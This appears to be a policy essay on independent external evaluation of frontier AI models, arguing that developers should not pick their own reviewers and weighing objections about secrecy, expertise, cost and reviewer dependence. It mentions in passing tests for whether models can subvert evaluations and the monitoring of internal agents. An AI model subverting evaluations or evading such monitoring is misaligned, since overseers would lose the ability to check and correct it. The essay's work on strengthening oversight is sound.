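Developers who sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. They must give evaluators adequate access, though the code does not define "adequate" precisely. They must also describe to the EU's AI Office how they ran the tests, but the public sees much less than the office does. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the office held about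 who should count as qualified and independent.

| Arrangement | Does it cover how tests were run? |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, if METR chooses to look, since it may assess practices as well as models |
| OpenAI's four pilots | Partly. Transluce reviews the quality of some tests, and Apollo asks whether the tests can draw out subversion |
| White House accord | No. It asks for an outside auditor or evaluator and leaves the terms to the company |
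| California's AB 1405 | No. It concerns who may audit |
| EU code of practice | Yes for the AI Office, but much less for the public |

### Reviewers the sponsor did not choose

In every one of these arrangements except the AI Office's own reviews, the developer picks the reviewer. The case against that runs as follows:

1. A sponsor usually gains from a reassuring result.
2. A sponsor who picks the reviewer can pick a lenient one, or decline to invite back a strict one.
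3. Outsiders often can't distinguish a lenient review from a thorough review that found nothing, because both produce a clean report.
4. A clean report from a reviewer the sponsor picked should therefore reassure outsiders less than the same report from a reviewer whom somebody else picked.

An invented example shows how much it can matter who chooses the reviewer. Suppose a system has a 50 per cent chance of having a serious flaw. Of ten qualified reviewers, seven would find the flaw 80 per cent of the time and three lenient ones only 20 per cent of the time, and none reports a flaw that isn't there. If an outside body picks the reviewer at random, a flawed system gets a clean report 38 per cent of the time, and a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 50 to about 28 per cent. If the sponsor knowingly picks a lenient reviewer, a flawed system gets a clean report 80 per cent of the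 time, and a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 44 per cent.

The third step of the argument is the most open to challenge. Leniency is easier to spot when a reviewer publishes the methods, the refused requests and the gaps, as METR and Transluce have tried to do. The second step also concerns only opportunity, not what any particular sponsor did. OpenAI chose investigators who published an embarrassing account of its agents. But bad news from a reviewer the sponsor picked is more believable than good news, so readers can learn little from that episode about how to treat a clean report.

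In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, criticises a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), partly agrees. It says third parties can add methodological independence and build confidence in safety claims, but only "where appropriate", which in practice leaves developers to decide when.

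**Secrecy** is the objection companies raise most, because an outsider who can see a model's design might leak it. The danger is real, but other industries already handle it. Companies open their books to financial auditors, and banks let attackers into their live systems under supervision. A developer can keep the material on its own premises, show the most sensitive parts to only a few of the reviewers, and publish a redacted report. With Google's support, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on 39 experts to work on such arrangements in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. None of these measures requires the developer to choose the reviewer. The developer needs only the right to object to a named person on security grounds, ideally with someone else deciding whether the objection is fair.

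**Scarce expertise** is harder to answer. Few people can evaluate advanced AI, and most of them have worked with the developers or hope to. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He is right if an audit means checking everything, but six people who choose at random what to examine can still deter steering, because nobody knows which record they will open. They can also examine the most important areas first. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes starting with the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions, and the alignment of the models. Letting an outside body assign reviewers doesn't require more reviewers, but it may rule some out for conflicts of interest, which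 makes the shortage worse at first. Joint teams from several organisations would help.

**Cost** matters because much of this work depends on donations, and access to a model is no use without the time and computing power to study it. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen found that outside testers often had one to two weeks before a release. Three investigators used $400,000 of computing in six days at OpenAI. That is a lot for a nonprofit but very little for a company of OpenAI's size, so the dispute over cost is mainly about who should pay. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund paid for by all the leading developers. Miles Brundage, quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), has suggested that in such schemes "auditees can pay but not select". Someone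 other than the contributors would still need to decide how the fund is spent, or the companies would be choosing their reviewers together.

**Reviewers who depend on continued access** may go easy on a developer even if someone else pays them, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted. The people they interview can be under pressure too. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them told reporters they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, colleagues who heard their account may tell the next evaluator less.

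Publishing the terms of a review, which some developers say lets reviewers protect themselves, helps readers discount a weak report but doesn't make the report stronger. Longer contracts would do more, since a reviewer with three guaranteed years has less to fear from one harsh finding. It would also do more to have an outside body rotate reviewers, because the developer couldn't reward a mild reviewer with more work. The most complete remedy is a legal right of entry. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, welcomed draft EU rules that would let the European Commission examine a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the machines that run it and anything the developer's own employees can access. An evaluator working for the Commission wouldn't need the developer to invite it back, but it would still need a budget. As the cuts at the Pentagon's test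 office showed, officials can shrink a reviewer's staff without reducing its legal powers.
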